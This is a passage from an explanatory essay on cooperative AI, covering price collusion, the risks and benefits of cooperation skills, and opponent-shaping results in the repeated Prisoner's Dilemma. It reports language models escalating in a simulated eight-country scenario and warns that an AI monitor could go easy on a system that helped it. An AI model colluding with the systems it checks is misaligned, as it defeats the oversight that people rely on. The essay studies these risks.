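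Regulators can make collusion harder by changing the market. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that making sellers set prices in larger steps can obstruct it. The designer of a prosocial agent can also count outsiders' losses in the agent's reward. In the two-shop example, high prices would then lower the total by at least £4 instead of raising it by £4. This works only if the designer knows who the outsiders are and can measure what they lose.

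### Should AI systems have these skills at all?

The main argument for teaching AI systems to encourage cooperation is that they will otherwise fight each other on their users' behalf. Hammond and colleagues stress that agents can each be faithful to their own users and still come into conflict if the users want different things. They describe a 2024 simulation in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even though peaceful alternatives were available. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds that cooperative AI systems could act together to restrain others that seek power.

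The same skills could weaken human oversight. Some safety methods use one AI system to check or challenge another, and depend on the two not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the systems learn to collude. An agent trained to return favours might be too lenient with a system it was supposed to monitor if that system had helped it. An agent fit for this job would need to recognise when cooperating is wrong, but few experiments in this area test that ability.

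Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. Cooperation by definition helps those who take part, whereas improvements in coercive skill may largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. Dafoe and colleagues also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. But they acknowledge that competition between groups probably drove much of this growth, which makes the historical argument less reassuring.

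Their hypothesis depends on the skills being widely shared, and the scores Zhou and colleagues report for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma show why. In these games, the shaper is M-FOS, and mutual cooperation gives each player about −1.

| Who can shape | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| First player only | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Both | −1.01 | −1.01 |

When both players can shape, each scores almost a full point more than it would if both were naive learners, as the hypothesis would predict. When only one can shape, it gets nearly all the gain. It also does better than it would against another shaper, so its owner has a reason to stop others from gaining the same ability, whereas Dafoe and colleagues argue that it is in people's interests to help others become better cooperators. Zhou and colleagues worry that such agents could worsen existing inequalities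 in computing resources.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had really transferred shaping methods to language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues have since done so with small models and obtained both cooperation and extreme exploitation.

A more selective approach is to develop skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest messages the recipient is free to ignore, reputation systems, and contracts that bind every party. Shaping does badly by this standard, because it needs nobody's agreement and a learner cannot easily ignore its own experience. The Reciprocator is a partial exception. It also shapes its co-player without agreement, but a naive learner paired with it gained almost as much as the Reciprocator did.
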